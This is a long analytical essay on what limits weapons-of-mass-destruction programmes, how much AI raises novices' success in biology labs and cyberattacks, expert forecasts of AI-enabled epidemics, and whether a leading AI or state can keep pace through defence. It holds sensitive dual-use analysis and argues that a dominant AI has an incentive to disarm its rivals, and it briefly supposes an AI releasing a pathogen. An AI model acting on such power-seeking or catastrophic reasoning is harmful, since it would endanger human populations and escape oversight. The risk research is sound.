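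Secrecy makes learning harder. A clandestine programme keeps its staff apart, so someone who has solved a problem may never meet the colleague who is stuck on it. Its leaders also tend to choose people for loyalty. Iraq replaced competent scientists with party loyalists, and a dentist ran one of South Africa's facilities. In *Barriers to Bioweapons*, an article that preceded the book of the same title, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012) argues that these problems held back small programmes as well as large ones. Buying more equipment is not enough to solve them. Inspectors in Libya found imported machines for enriching uranium still in their crates, because nobody there knew how to use them.

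Experts can overlook how much they know. Soon after the 2001 letters, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley asked a former Soviet weapons scientist whether terrorists could make an anthrax weapon. He said it would be easy. She then asked him to go through the work step by step, and at each step he thought of something else the terrorists would need to know. By the end he had changed his mind. Former American weapons scientists reacted in much the same way.

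The political scientist Jacques Hymans admires the book but thinks its failure to define success is a serious gap (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016, *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3*). An army wants a weapon that hits a chosen target, works at a predictable time and spares its own troops, but a group that wants to kill as many people as possible needs none of this. Hymans notes that the Sverdlovsk leak might have killed tens of thousands if the wind had blown towards the city, even though the Soviet Union was then still years from large-scale tests of its anthrax weapon.

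He also asks how the Soviet programme achieved so much if it was as badly organised as the book claims. He tentatively suggests that its size and disorder gave scientists some freedom from Moscow, whereas Iraqi scientists had no such freedom from Saddam Hussein. He also questions whether South Africa's programme failed, since it produced the assassination weapons the government had asked for.

The main argument still holds for military programmes despite these objections, but it is weaker when applied to mass murder. The Soviet and American cases show that building a dependable weapon takes many years and a large organisation. Aum Shinrikyo is the most relevant case for an attacker who does not care about dependability, and a better-run group might avoid several of the causes of its failure.

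### Which of these limits AI might weaken

*AI and Cheap Weapons*, an essay on the spread of dangerous AI systems, argues that Aum Shinrikyo had plenty of money but understood too little about the weapons it was working on. A capable AI could supply the missing expertise, and would matter most for weapons that mainly require expertise. It would help less with nuclear weapons, because enrichment plants would still be expensive.

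The essay is probably right about knowledge that people can write down. An AI system can explain a published method, translate it, point out a mistake or suggest what to try next. It is less clear that such help can replace practice. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues in the podcast that new tools create new problems, and that a user needs experience to tell whether a failure is the tool's fault or their own. When her interviewer asked about a machine that could look at a dish of cells and tell a beginner whether they were healthy, she doubted that any machine could capture that kind of judgement. She said this no later than early 2024, and AI has advanced a great deal since then. History cannot show whether she was right, so the question has to be tested in experiments with beginners.

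AI might also weaken organisational limits, a possibility that has received less attention. Suppose each member of a conspiracy has a 2 per cent chance per year of exposing it, by defecting or making a mistake. A group of 50 then has a 64 per cent chance of exposure in a year, and a group of five has about 10 per cent. If AI systems could do the work of 45 specialists, they would make secrecy much easier. A leader would also no longer have to choose between loyal people and competent ones. However, a group that used a commercial AI service would leave a record of its plans with a company that might be watching for them.

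Other limits would change less. Somebody would still have to buy equipment and do the physical work without being poisoned or infected. Bad leadership would remain a problem. Asahara's cult was distracted by plans for earthquake machines and giant mirrors in space, and a leader who ignores human experts may ignore an AI as well.

### Tabarrok's case for a stable balance

Maxwell Tabarrok, a writer on economics, argued in 2023 that the balance between attack and defence rarely changes much, even when technology changes a lot. His main evidence is that the worldwide rate of deaths in war from 1400 to 2013 varied greatly from year to year but had almost no long-run trend. The rate around 1640, when armies fought with swords and horses, was about the same as around 1940, when they had tanks and bombers.

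He finds a similar pattern in computing. The cost of computing power has fallen about ten-million-fold since the 1970s, so an ordinary criminal now has a machine that few governments could once have matched. Yet computer crime has not grown to threaten a large share of the online economy. American military spending on computer security rose by about 4 per cent a year between 1980 and 2020, roughly in line with the growth of the economy and of the part of it that had moved online. The price of reading a human genome has also fallen about a million-fold, with no noticeable rise in biological attacks.

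Tabarrok suggests that the balance between attack and defence is stable because attackers must also defend themselves. Invaders must hold what they conquer, and hackers must protect their own computers. A technology that makes attack easier therefore leaves everyone more exposed, including the side that uses it. He concludes that anyone who expects AI to upset the balance needs strong evidence.

### Why a steady record can mislead

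Death rates in war are a poor measure of how hard it is to attack. Defence was unusually strong on the Western Front in the First World War, and the death rate was enormous because neither side could win quickly. The rate may depend more on how many losses a society will accept before it gives up. It is also only loosely stable, ranging from about 1 to 100 deaths per 100,000 people a year, or from 80,000 to eight million deaths a year in a world of eight billion.

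A rare disaster can also be missing from a long-run average. Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of an attack that kills a tenth of humanity. This would add an average of 10 deaths per 100,000 people a year, as much as a fairly serious war. But there is a 55 per cent chance that no such attack would occur in 600 years. The weapons that could cause one have existed for only about 80 years, so its absence from the record is even weaker evidence that the risk is low.

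Losses may have stayed stable because spending on defence grew. Spending on computer security that grows by 4 per cent a year increases nearly fivefold in 40 years. People also choose what to expose. Shops and banks moved online partly because cryptographers in the 1970s invented a way for strangers to communicate securely, which greatly helped the defender. Without that invention, companies would have kept more of their business offline, and computer crime might still have taken only a small share of the online economy. Tabarrok's data are therefore consistent with large changes in the balance between attack and defence that people adapted to. The dispute over WMD is about how much such adaptation costs.

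Nuclear weapons are the clearest exception to his argument. They made it possible to destroy a city in seconds, and a defender still pays far more to stop a missile than an attacker pays to build one. But deaths in war have been much lower since 1945 than in the three decades before, probably in part because of deterrence, so a graph of war deaths doesn't show how sharply the cost of stopping an attack rose.

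Humanity's long survival is also hard to interpret, because survivors would see the same unbroken record whether they had been safe or lucky. This problem applies only to disasters that leave nobody to record them. An attack that killed a tenth of humanity would have left plenty of people to record it, so the absence of such an attack is evidence that the risk is low, though weak evidence for the reasons above.

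A temporary change in the balance can also have permanent effects. States have often conquered their neighbours during a brief military advantage, and the later loss of that advantage did not undo the harm to the conquered. Tabarrok's explanation works best for rivals who fear the same weapons, and does not fit a cult that expects to survive the apocalypse or an AI that could release a pathogen without being vulnerable to it.

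His data are evidence against predictions that every cheaper technology will bring a wave of destruction. Cheap genome sequencing is a good example, although it only makes genetic material easier to read and does not supply the skills that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes. The data are much less useful for estimating the chance of a single catastrophe.

### Few cases and many secrets

Bleek knows of only two private efforts to make and release anthrax or any other biological weapon meant to spread through the air: Aum Shinrikyo's and the 2001 letters. Neither caused mass deaths, but even if one such attempt in five did, there would be a 64 per cent chance that neither of two attempts would. Simpler attacks add a little evidence. In 1984 followers of the guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh made about 750 people in Oregon ill with salmonella, and nobody died.

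Some failures may still be unknown. The authorities did not notice Aum Shinrikyo's biological attacks at the time, and might never have learned of them if the cult had disbanded before 1995. Unknown failures would mean success is rarer than the known cases suggest. Some successful state programmes may also have remained secret because no government used the weapons.

Even the famous cases rest on limited testimony. Japanese investigators concentrated on Aum Shinrikyo's chemical attacks, and nobody seems to have questioned the cult's leading members closely about the biological ones until the interviews reported in *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and Leighton, 2011). Some of those members were on death row, and the interviews were published about 16 years after the subway attack. Zilinskas reports that the Soviet government's documents remain classified. Most of what outsiders know comes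 from former Biopreparat employees, who were not told why their leaders made the most important decisions.

The number of people able to attempt such attacks may also change. If each serious attempt has a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 5 per cent with five attempts in a generation and about 87 per cent with 200. Attempts have mostly been rare so far, because few people have had both the skill and the desire to kill on that scale.

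## Trials, tests and forecasts of what AI adds to attack and defence

AI could increase both the number of people able to attempt an attack and the share of attempts that succeed. Researchers define uplift as how much using an AI system improves a person's chance of completing a harmful task. If every attempt costs the same and succeeds with probability p, an attacker needs 1/p attempts on average for one success, so uplift that doubles p halves the average cost of a successful attack. The offence-defence balance depends just as much on how AI changes the defender's costs, but researchers have studied that far less.

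### A trial with 153 novices

The best evidence on how much AI improves people's abilities in biology comes from a trial in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025 (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly split them into two groups. One group could use the internet but no AI, while the other could also use the newest large language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

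For eight weeks, the participants worked four hours a day on tasks that model the construction of a virus from its genetic sequence. They had a fully equipped laboratory and could try each task as often as they liked. Both groups first received safety training and a four-hour introduction to using language models, but no instruction in laboratory techniques. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

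The main measure was completion of three core tasks. Four of the 77 novices with AI completed them (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). That difference of one success is too small to suggest that AI made novices less likely to succeed.

### What the null result excludes

The trial's 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI having cut the success rate by three quarters or having raised it from 6.6 per cent to about 17 per cent.

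The result is hard to reconcile with a very large effect. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that 40 per cent of the AI group would succeed, and the median outside forecaster expected 27 per cent. If the true rate had been 27 per cent, the chance of four or fewer successes among 77 people would have been about one in a million.

The trial provides much weaker evidence about moderate effects. If AI doubled the odds of success, the success rate would rise from 6.6 to about 12 per cent, and the number of attempts needed for one success would fall from about 15 to about 8, which would matter a good deal to an attacker. Hong and colleagues calculate that a trial like theirs would have only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, and a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling.

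So few people finished that the researchers also fitted a statistical model to the results of all five tasks in the study. They estimated from this model that AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to complete a typical task, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5 per cent probability that AI helps at all. The model's direct estimate for the whole sequence of three core tasks is 1.32, well below the nearly threefold uplift obtained by multiplying 1.4 across them. The researchers chose this analysis after low completion rates had become a problem, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they registered in advance.

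Other results also suggested that AI helped. The share of participants who reached each step was higher in the AI group for 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. In the AI group, 69 per cent succeeded in keeping human cells alive, compared with 55 per cent of the other group, and they did so about six days sooner. Faster progress might lead to more completed work for an attacker with more than eight weeks, but the trial could not test this.

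The trial also covered only part of what an attacker has to do. Participants did not have to buy materials or set up a laboratory, and they practised the steps separately instead of joining them into one project. They also did not have to work in secret, which was a heavy burden for Aum Shinrikyo. AI could therefore help a lot with the tasks in the trial but reduce the total cost of an attack only a little. It might also help with parts the trial left out, such as planning and purchasing.

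### Wrong answers and unpractised hands

Whether the trial's result will last depends on why the models helped so little. One likely reason is tacit knowledge, the practical skill whose absence held back several earlier weapons programmes. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video shows how the hands should move.

The models also gave bad advice. In one task they frequently produced incorrect genetic sequences and recommended the wrong supplies. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, says in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* (2026) that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and the research organisation RAND later analysed the participants' conversations with the models. They found frequent errors and concluded that tacit knowledge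 was not the only barrier, according to the summary in Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*.

This makes the null result less reassuring about the future. A better model may still be unable to teach manual skill, but it will probably make fewer mistakes about genetic sequences. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that newer tools specialised in biology already make fewer such mistakes, and they warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst that current AI could do.

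Novices may also not have used the models as well as they could have. Two in five never uploaded a picture for the AI to examine. However, people who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells, so using them more would probably not have been enough by itself.

Novices gain much more from AI when the work stays on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87). The models alone often did better than novices using them. On a test of practical problems in virology, Hindustan Times reports average scores of 22 per cent for leading human experts, 28 per cent for novices with AI, and 55 to 61 per cent for the latest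 models on their own. A novice who copied the answers of one of those models would have roughly doubled their score. Novices could therefore gain more from AI through better habits or a better interface, even if the models did not improve.

The two studies are compatible, because an AI that is excellent at answering questions can still be of limited use to someone who doesn't know what to ask or can't see that a dish of cells is dying. The laboratory trial is getting old, though. Participants got OpenAI's GPT-5 only in the trial's last fortnight, and no published trial seems to have repeated the experiment with models from 2026. In a post for the research organisation METR (2026), one of the trial's authors proposes running such trials about every six months. He adds that this one tested only novices, and that trials with teams of experts working on new weapons would be much harder to design.

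### Developers' thresholds

According to METR, AI companies typically have a few days to a few weeks to test a finished model before its planned release, which is too little time for an eight-week trial. They used to rely on written tests. If a model did worse than experts on biology questions, the company could argue that it was unlikely to be much help to an attacker. Leading models now beat experts on most of these tests, so companies can no longer make that argument.

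The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. A company can reasonably take this precaution without having shown that its model gives such help. It is also consistent with the laboratory trial, which could not rule out moderate uplift.

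Anthropic has one threshold for help with known chemical or biological weapons and a higher one for help with novel weapons. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, it judged that its models had reached the first but not the second. It also said that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. The system card is Anthropic's own assessment of products it wanted to sell.

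The company had tested experts as well as novices. In a trial published with an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 out of 1 on written plans when they had AI and 0.37 with only the internet. None of the plans was fully workable. The UK government's AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that leading models could reliably write laboratory protocols for making viruses and bacteria. But all of this evidence concerns written answers, and the laboratory trial showed how far those can be from finished work.

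A threshold also doesn't measure cost. For a state that already has laboratories and trained staff, AI might save a few months of work in a programme that costs billions. The same help might raise a novice's chance of success from none to small. The effect on novices may matter more to a defender, whose budget has to grow with the combined efforts of all its opponents. Anthropic's judgement covers both kinds of attacker, and it does not estimate how many new attackers the company's models could create.

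### Cyberattacks and repairs

What AI adds to attack and defence should be easier to measure in computer security. Attackers and defenders can use the same AI to search the same program, and researchers can count the flaws each side finds.

Nobody has produced a single ratio comparing what AI adds to attack and defence across cyber conflict. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) collects nine arguments that cyber conflict favours attackers, who can choose whom to strike and when, and nine that it favours defenders, who design their own networks and can watch what happens on them. It also lists 48 other claims about the character of cyber conflict. Lohn considered how AI might change each of these and identified 44 possible effects, some of which help attackers and some defenders. He concludes that the field is too varied for one answer.

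He also mentions that published estimates of the cost of a cyberattack differ by a factor of a million. Any cost-exchange ratio that used those estimates without specifying the kind of attack would be just as uncertain.

On the defensive side, Google used AI to find a flaw that human reviewers had missed in SQLite, a widely used database program, and the flaw was fixed before the code was released. Bengio and colleagues report growing evidence that criminals and state-linked groups use AI tools in real cyberattacks, although much of this evidence comes from the AI companies' own analyses.

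Google's success does not help an organisation that fails to install the repair. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* cites a British government survey in which only 32 per cent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. Forty per cent had adopted two-factor authentication, which requires proof of identity in addition to a password, and 19 per cent had given staff security training in the previous year.

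Firms have often escaped harm from this kind of neglect because skilled attackers are scarce and prefer richer victims. Suppose that breaking into a small firm takes $10,000 worth of expert labour and brings in $2,000 on average. A criminal who wants to make a profit won't attack it. If AI cuts the cost of the labour to $1,000, the same firm becomes worth attacking, even though its defences haven't changed. Attacks on such firms could therefore rise sharply.

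AI may also shorten the time defenders have to fix flaws. If attackers need 30 days to exploit a flaw after a fix is released, a firm that installs fixes within 14 days is safe. If AI cuts the 30 days to three, that firm is exposed for up to 11 days unless it starts installing fixes within three. This is the main reason to doubt that better tools for finding flaws will automatically favour defenders, because the benefit depends on people installing the fixes, and many are slow to do so.

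### Why patching is a poor guide to biology

Software is easier to defend than living things in several ways. An engineer can test a repair on a copy of the program and then send it to a million computers for almost nothing, whereas a vaccine has to go through human trials, and somebody has to manufacture and deliver every dose. A company can also restore lost files from a backup, while deaths from a disease are permanent.

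AI also speeds up work on a computer much more than work in a factory or a clinic. Suppose it takes nine days to find a software flaw and write a repair, and one day to install it. AI that does the first part ten times faster reduces the total from 10 days to 1.9. Now suppose a vaccine takes 10 days to design and 90 to test and manufacture. Designing it ten times faster reduces the total only from 100 days to 91. AI might shorten clinical trials and manufacturing too, but probably by much less than tenfold.

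The attacker faces a similar limit in biology. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* points out that making a biological weapon requires a laboratory, whereas a person can launch a cyberattack from a laptop. An AI that transforms cyberattacks might therefore help a biological attacker much less, at least while people still have to do the laboratory work.

So rapid progress on both sides of computer security doesn't settle whether AI will help attackers or defenders more in biology. That depends largely on which side has more physical work left after AI has done the intellectual work. Defenders can do some of their physical work in advance, by stockpiling respirators or cleaning indoor air.

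### Forecasts of a human-caused epidemic

Trials measure single tasks, so to estimate the risk of a catastrophe, researchers have asked people to judge how all the obstacles combine. The largest such study is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025). In it, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong records in forecasting tournaments estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then estimated it again, assuming AI had reached various levels of ability.

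*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) describes a later survey by the same institute, which used the laboratory trial. The 77 participants were 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 "superforecasters", the institute's word for generalists with a record of accurate predictions. Unlike in the first study, the question also covered outbreaks that caused $1 trillion of damage. The table gives the median estimates from both studies, but includes only the experts' estimates from the first.

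| Survey | Assumption | Risk in 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 study | None | 0.3% |
| 2025 study | AI equals the best team of virologists on a test of practical problems | 1.5% |
| 2025 study | AI enables half of non-experts to make an influenza virus | 1.25% |
| 2025 study | The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |
| Later survey | 5% of novices with AI succeed in a repeat of the trial | 0.3% |
| Later survey | 25% succeed with AI and 5% without | 0.7% |
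| Later survey | 50% succeed | 1.3% |

The safeguards in the fourth row are measures against tricks that get round a model's refusals, and a law requiring companies that sell synthetic genetic material to check their customers and orders. The experts thought these would remove most of the added risk. Reducing the annual risk from 1.25 to 0.4 per cent would prevent at least 850 deaths a year on average, since each epidemic in the question kills more than 100,000 people. At the $10 million per death used in the missile-defence estimate, the safeguards would be worth at least $8.5 billion a year in that scenario. The estimates do not include the cost of the safeguards. They also concern prevention, so they do not show how much vaccines or clean air would reduce the risk.

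Most participants thought that AI would not match the best virologists on the test in the second row until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. Taken literally, the experts' earlier answers implied that their forecast should then rise to 1.5 per cent. Yet in the later survey, held after o3's result, the median was again 0.3 per cent before participants learned the trial's outcome. The two surveys had different participants, and some may have assumed that safeguards would be in place. People may also give too much weight to an achievement while it is hypothetical and less once it has happened. In either case, the fivefold increase is weak evidence about the actual risk.

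The laboratory trial let the institute check forecasters against a real result, which is unusual. The median participant predicted that 12 per cent of novices would succeed without AI and 27 per cent with it. Virologists were the least accurate, predicting 30 and 40 per cent, while superforecasters predicted 8 and 16 per cent. The samples were small, but the virologists' error resembles that of the former weapons scientists whom Ben Ouagrham-Gormley interviewed, who at first overlooked how much they knew.

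When the participants learned the result, 26 of the 65 who answered again lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. This modest change seems reasonable, because a novice's skill in the laboratory is only one of many obstacles to an attack. For the same reason, the participants expected a fivefold uplift to increase the risk only about twofold.

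The participants expected that 7 per cent of the AI group would succeed if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11 per cent if it were repeated in 2030. Those figures may be too low. Parry and colleagues note that AI's scores on written tests have risen faster than most forecasters expected, though performance in a laboratory could improve more slowly.

Individual estimates also varied widely around the medians. In the later survey's first round, the middle half of the estimates ran from 0.005 per cent to 1 per cent, a 200-fold range. Events will not soon show who was right. The chance of a decade without such an epidemic is 97 per cent if the true risk is 0.3 per cent a year, and still 86 per cent if it is 1.5 per cent a year.

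### The missing measurement of defence

Governments and companies have begun to fund AI for biological defence. The UK is setting up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic, much of it as access to their models. According to the government's announcement, reproduced in the St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain: Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab*, the lab will first work on detecting outbreaks earlier and developing vaccines and treatments faster. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* puts the wider national initiative at £165 million. We can't tell from these budgets and aims how many days sooner a laboratory with AI would detect an outbreak, or how much less a vaccine would cost.

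Researchers have a rough estimate of how much AI helps an attacker. If it makes a novice 1.42 times as likely to complete a task, the average cost of a success falls by about 30 per cent. If the same AI cut the cost of an equally effective defence by 10 per cent, the ratio of defensive to offensive cost would rise by 28 per cent, to the attacker's advantage. If it halved the cost of defence, the ratio would fall by 29 per cent, to the defender's advantage. Nobody seems to have measured the reduction for defenders in a comparable trial, so it is not known whether AI raises or lowers the ratio, or by how much.

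The missing comparison would give the same AI systems to people doing an attacker's work and people doing a defender's, and measure how much each side's costs change for a stated level of harm. Researchers could test the defensive half without doing anything dangerous, by randomly assigning public health teams to work with or without AI on a simulated outbreak and recording how long they took to identify it and choose a response. Later stages of defence, such as vaccine trials and manufacturing, would be harder to test because they would not easily fit into an eight-week experiment.

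Money is probably not the main obstacle to running such trials. The novice trial cost $1.9 million, according to METR, less than the $2.9 million spent on LAB-Bench, a widely used written test of biology. But it took a team of four more than a year to organise, and METR's author thinks people able to run such studies are harder to find than funding.

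## Whether a powerful AI could keep pace by spending on defence

Even if AI makes defence dearer relative to attack, a defender with enough money can live with a bad ratio. For a powerful AI, or a state that leads in AI, what matters is how much richer than its rivals it would have to be, and for how long. Some people think that no realistic lead would be enough. Their argument, which appears mostly in essays and online discussions, has four premises:

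1. Rivals remain, and they control resources that the leader does not.
2. At least one rival can afford a weapon that would ruin the leader or the people it protects.
3. Cancelling such a weapon costs the leader k times what it costs the rival to add it, where k is the cost-exchange ratio and is much larger than 1.
4. One success is enough for the rival, so the leader has to stop every attack for as long as rivals remain.

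If all four are true, steady spending on defence eventually fails, and the leader has a reason to disarm its rivals while it can.

The argument is unusual because it treats the AI as a defender, while most early work on the subject treated AI as the attacker. For example, *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2014) surveyed ways of dealing with the danger to humanity from artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of the intellectual work that people do.

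AI itself could make a ruinous weapon affordable to some rival. *AI and Cheap Weapons* predicts that the price of software that can design weapons will keep falling, so more people could afford a design each year even if materials cost the same. James Fearon, in an essay for Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), argues that AGI will not end the mutual vulnerability of nuclear powers but could put WMD within reach of many more people. If he is right on both points, a leader in AI would face new opponents and remain vulnerable to the old ones. The trials with novices, which found little or no effect on finished laboratory work, suggest that AI had not widened access to WMD in this way by 2025.

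The premises about cost and repeated success need to be tested separately, because a leader could outspend every rival by the required factor and still fail once through bad luck. The conclusion about disarming rivals also depends on deterrence and agreements failing, and trying to disarm them could start the war it was meant to prevent.

### How much richer the leader must be

Suppose the leader owns L and its rival owns R. The rival spends a share a of its resources on attack, and the leader spends a share d on defence. The leader keeps pace if

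L / R ≥ k × a / d

If k is 100, the leader needs 1,000 times the rival's resources when it spends a tenth of its own on defence and the rival spends everything on attack. If the rival also spends only a tenth, the leader needs 100 times as much. These values are illustrative. The table also includes two ratios from the missile-defence estimates for a $20 million missile, about 10 if every satellite gets a shot and about 3,300 if the attacker launches everything at once.

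| Cost-exchange ratio (k) | Lead needed if the rival spends everything | Lead needed if the rival spends a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 times | Equal resources |
| 10 | 100 times | 10 times |
| 100 | 1,000 times | 100 times |
| 3,300 | 33,000 times | 3,300 times |

A leader with 1,000 times its rival's resources owns 99.9 per cent of their combined total. The American economy is very roughly a thousand times as large as North Korea's. The gap between the United States and China, the two states most likely to lead in AI, is so much smaller that denial would fail even if defence cost only 10 times as much as attack.

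Growth could change this, because a leader that keeps growing faster than its rival can eventually outspend it by enough to overcome any fixed cost-exchange ratio. If the leader starts with 100 times the rival's resources and grows by 10 per cent a year while the rival grows by 3 per cent, it will have 1,000 times the rival's resources after about 35 years. If AI let the leader double its economy every year while the rival stood still, it would reach 1,000 times in less than three and a half years and 33,000 times in less than nine.

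Carl Shulman, a researcher who has long written about AI risk, thinks such a difference is possible. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, he said that a major power left out of an AI-driven industrial expansion would be helpless before one that had gone through it. If both sides instead have capable AI and enough factories, their economies might grow at similar rates and the gap would stay the same. A lead in total resources also helps less with defences that more spending cannot speed up, such as new vaccines.

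The ratio k may also change while the leader is growing. If AI halves the price of a weapon and leaves the price of stopping it unchanged, k doubles, and the leader has to double its lead to stay as well defended as before.

### Many rivals

If there are several rivals, the leader has to count their combined spending, but how much this matters depends on the kind of defence. Suppose each rival has one unit of resources and spends all of it on a single attack, while the leader again spends a tenth of its resources on defence.

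With k at 100, a consumable defence takes 100 units for each rival, so the leader needs 1,000 units of resources for each. Suppose instead that the leader can build reusable layers, each of which costs 100 units and stops nine in ten of the attacks that reach it. To keep the chance that anything gets through to no more than about one in a million, the leader needs six layers against one attack, and one more for each tenfold increase in the number of attacks.

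| Number of rivals | Leader's resources, consumable defence | Leader's resources, reusable defence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 6,000 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 7,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 9,000 |

Against one rival, the reusable defence costs six times as much, but against 1,000 it costs less than a hundredth as much. In this calculation, as in Lohn's model of network defence, the assumption most likely to be wrong is that the layers fail independently.

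It also assumes that all rivals attack in the same way. If they could choose among 20 methods, each needing its own nine layers, the leader would need 180,000 units instead of 9,000. The number of different weapons therefore matters much more than the number of people who own them for a leader that relies on reusable defences.

Adding up the rivals' budgets probably overstates the threat to the leader, because rivals often fear one another, and a state that arms against its neighbour may have no money left to arm against the leader. But the leader cannot ignore those weapons, because they can sometimes be used against it too.

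### A small risk every year

Suppose the leader has bought enough defence to reduce the chance of ruin to 1 per cent a year. Its chance of surviving a century is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, and its chance of surviving five centuries is less than 1 per cent. Any constant annual risk, however small, makes ruin almost certain over a long enough period. This is the strongest part of the argument about keeping pace, because it holds even when defence is cheap.

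The result changes if the risk keeps falling, and it depends heavily on how fast the risk falls early on. If the risk starts at 1 per cent a year and halves every decade, the chance of surviving the first century is about 82 per cent, and the chance of surviving indefinitely is about the same, because nearly all the danger comes in the first few decades. If the risk halves only every 50 years, the chance of surviving indefinitely is about 37 per cent.

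If the leader's yearly risk of ruin falls too slowly, ruin is still certain eventually. Suppose the risk is 1 per cent a year in the first decade, half a per cent in the second, a third of a per cent in the third, and so on. The leader would have a 59 per cent chance of lasting 1,000 years but no chance of surviving for ever, because the yearly risks add up without limit.

A steady budget can keep reducing risk only if defences accumulate. For example, the leader might spend one unit a year on layers of defence that each cost one unit to build and a twentieth of a unit a year to maintain, with each layer halving the annual risk. After 14 years the leader would have about ten layers, and the annual risk would have fallen from 1 per cent to about one in 100,000. The number of layers would level off near 20, when upkeep takes the whole budget, leaving an annual risk of about one in 100 million.

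So steady spending can work, but it fails when each year's defence is used up or becomes obsolete. If rivals learned to defeat one layer a year, the leader in this example would never get beyond its first. A leader that has to replace its interceptors every five years, like the satellites in CBO's design for Golden Dome, is much closer to this case than one that has installed filters in its buildings.

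The annual risk also depends on how often anyone attacks. A 1 per cent risk could mean that an attack is certain each year and the defence has a 99 per cent chance of stopping it, or that an attack comes once in 50 years and the defence has a 50 per cent chance of stopping it. In the second case, making attacks rarer may reduce the risk much more cheaply than improving the defence.

### Do defence costs grow exponentially?

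Some people who want to limit the spread of powerful AI go further, claiming that as threats and rivals multiply, the cost of defence grows exponentially while the cost of attack grows only linearly. Their example is an attacker who starts two pandemics at once, which they think would cost far less than preparing for several.

The cost of defending against separate threats normally grows in proportion to their number. If guarding against each threat takes 1 per cent of the leader's resources, ten threats take 10 per cent and twenty take 20 per cent. The cost would grow exponentially if every combination of threats needed its own defence, since ten threats can combine in 1,023 ways and twenty in more than a million. But two outbreaks at once mostly require more of the same things, such as hospital beds and vaccine factories. Being ready for two might cost twice as much as being ready for one,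 or less if the defences are reusable, as respirators are.

A better argument that costs would grow rapidly is that each defence must become more reliable as threats multiply. If the number of threats rises tenfold and the leader wants the same overall risk, each defence can fail only a tenth as often. Suppose that halving a defence's failure rate doubles its cost. Each defence then costs ten times as much, and there are ten times as many of them, so the total rises a hundredfold. The total cost therefore grows with the square of the number of threats, which is steep but far slower than exponential growth.

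The distinction matters because economies grow exponentially. Suppose a new threat appears every two years, and guarding against each one costs 1 per cent of the leader's starting resources a year from then on. A leader that spends a tenth of its resources on defence will exhaust that budget after 20 years if its resources don't grow, but will never exhaust it if they grow by 3 per cent a year. Anyone claiming that no leader could keep up would have to show that new threats appear at an accelerating rate, or that each costs more to guard against than the last. AI might cause either, but neither follows from there being many threats.

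The remaining part of the claim concerns weak spots. An attacker needs to pay for only one threat, the one the leader has neglected. In *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, otto.barten and Martin (2025) recommend several imperfect layers of protection, so that one layer may stop an attack that gets through another. They point out that this fails if winning in a single field, such as biology or computer security, is enough for an attacker to take over everything. Strong computer security would then be no help against an unstoppable pathogen.

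There may be a weapon that no amount of money can block. For that weapon k has no finite value, and no lead in resources would be large enough. If an attacker could afford even one such weapon, denial would fail, however well the leader defended against all the others. The usual candidates, such as bacteria built from mirror-image molecules, are still hypothetical, so it is hard to say what defending against them would cost.

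### Copying the rival's strategy

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, has suggested a reason why a leader should at least be able to hold its position, based on a proof about simple games such as noughts and crosses. The proof shows that the second player cannot have a strategy that always wins. If there were one, the first player could make any opening move and then follow that strategy as if going second. An extra mark never hurts, so both players would win, which is impossible.

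The strategy-stealing assumption extends this reasoning to competition for influence over the future. Under this assumption, whoever holds most of the resources can keep their share of influence by copying any rival's strategy. If people, and AI systems working for them, begin with 99 per cent of the world's resources, they should end with roughly 99 per cent of the influence. Christiano said the assumption might fail, and he sees making it true as a research goal.

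If it holds, the high cost of blocking a rival's weapon does not necessarily decide the outcome, because the leading state can spend its money in other ways. If its rivals recruit supporters, build factories or make alliances, it can do the same on a larger scale. It will often have better options than copying them, but it can fall back on copying when it doesn't.

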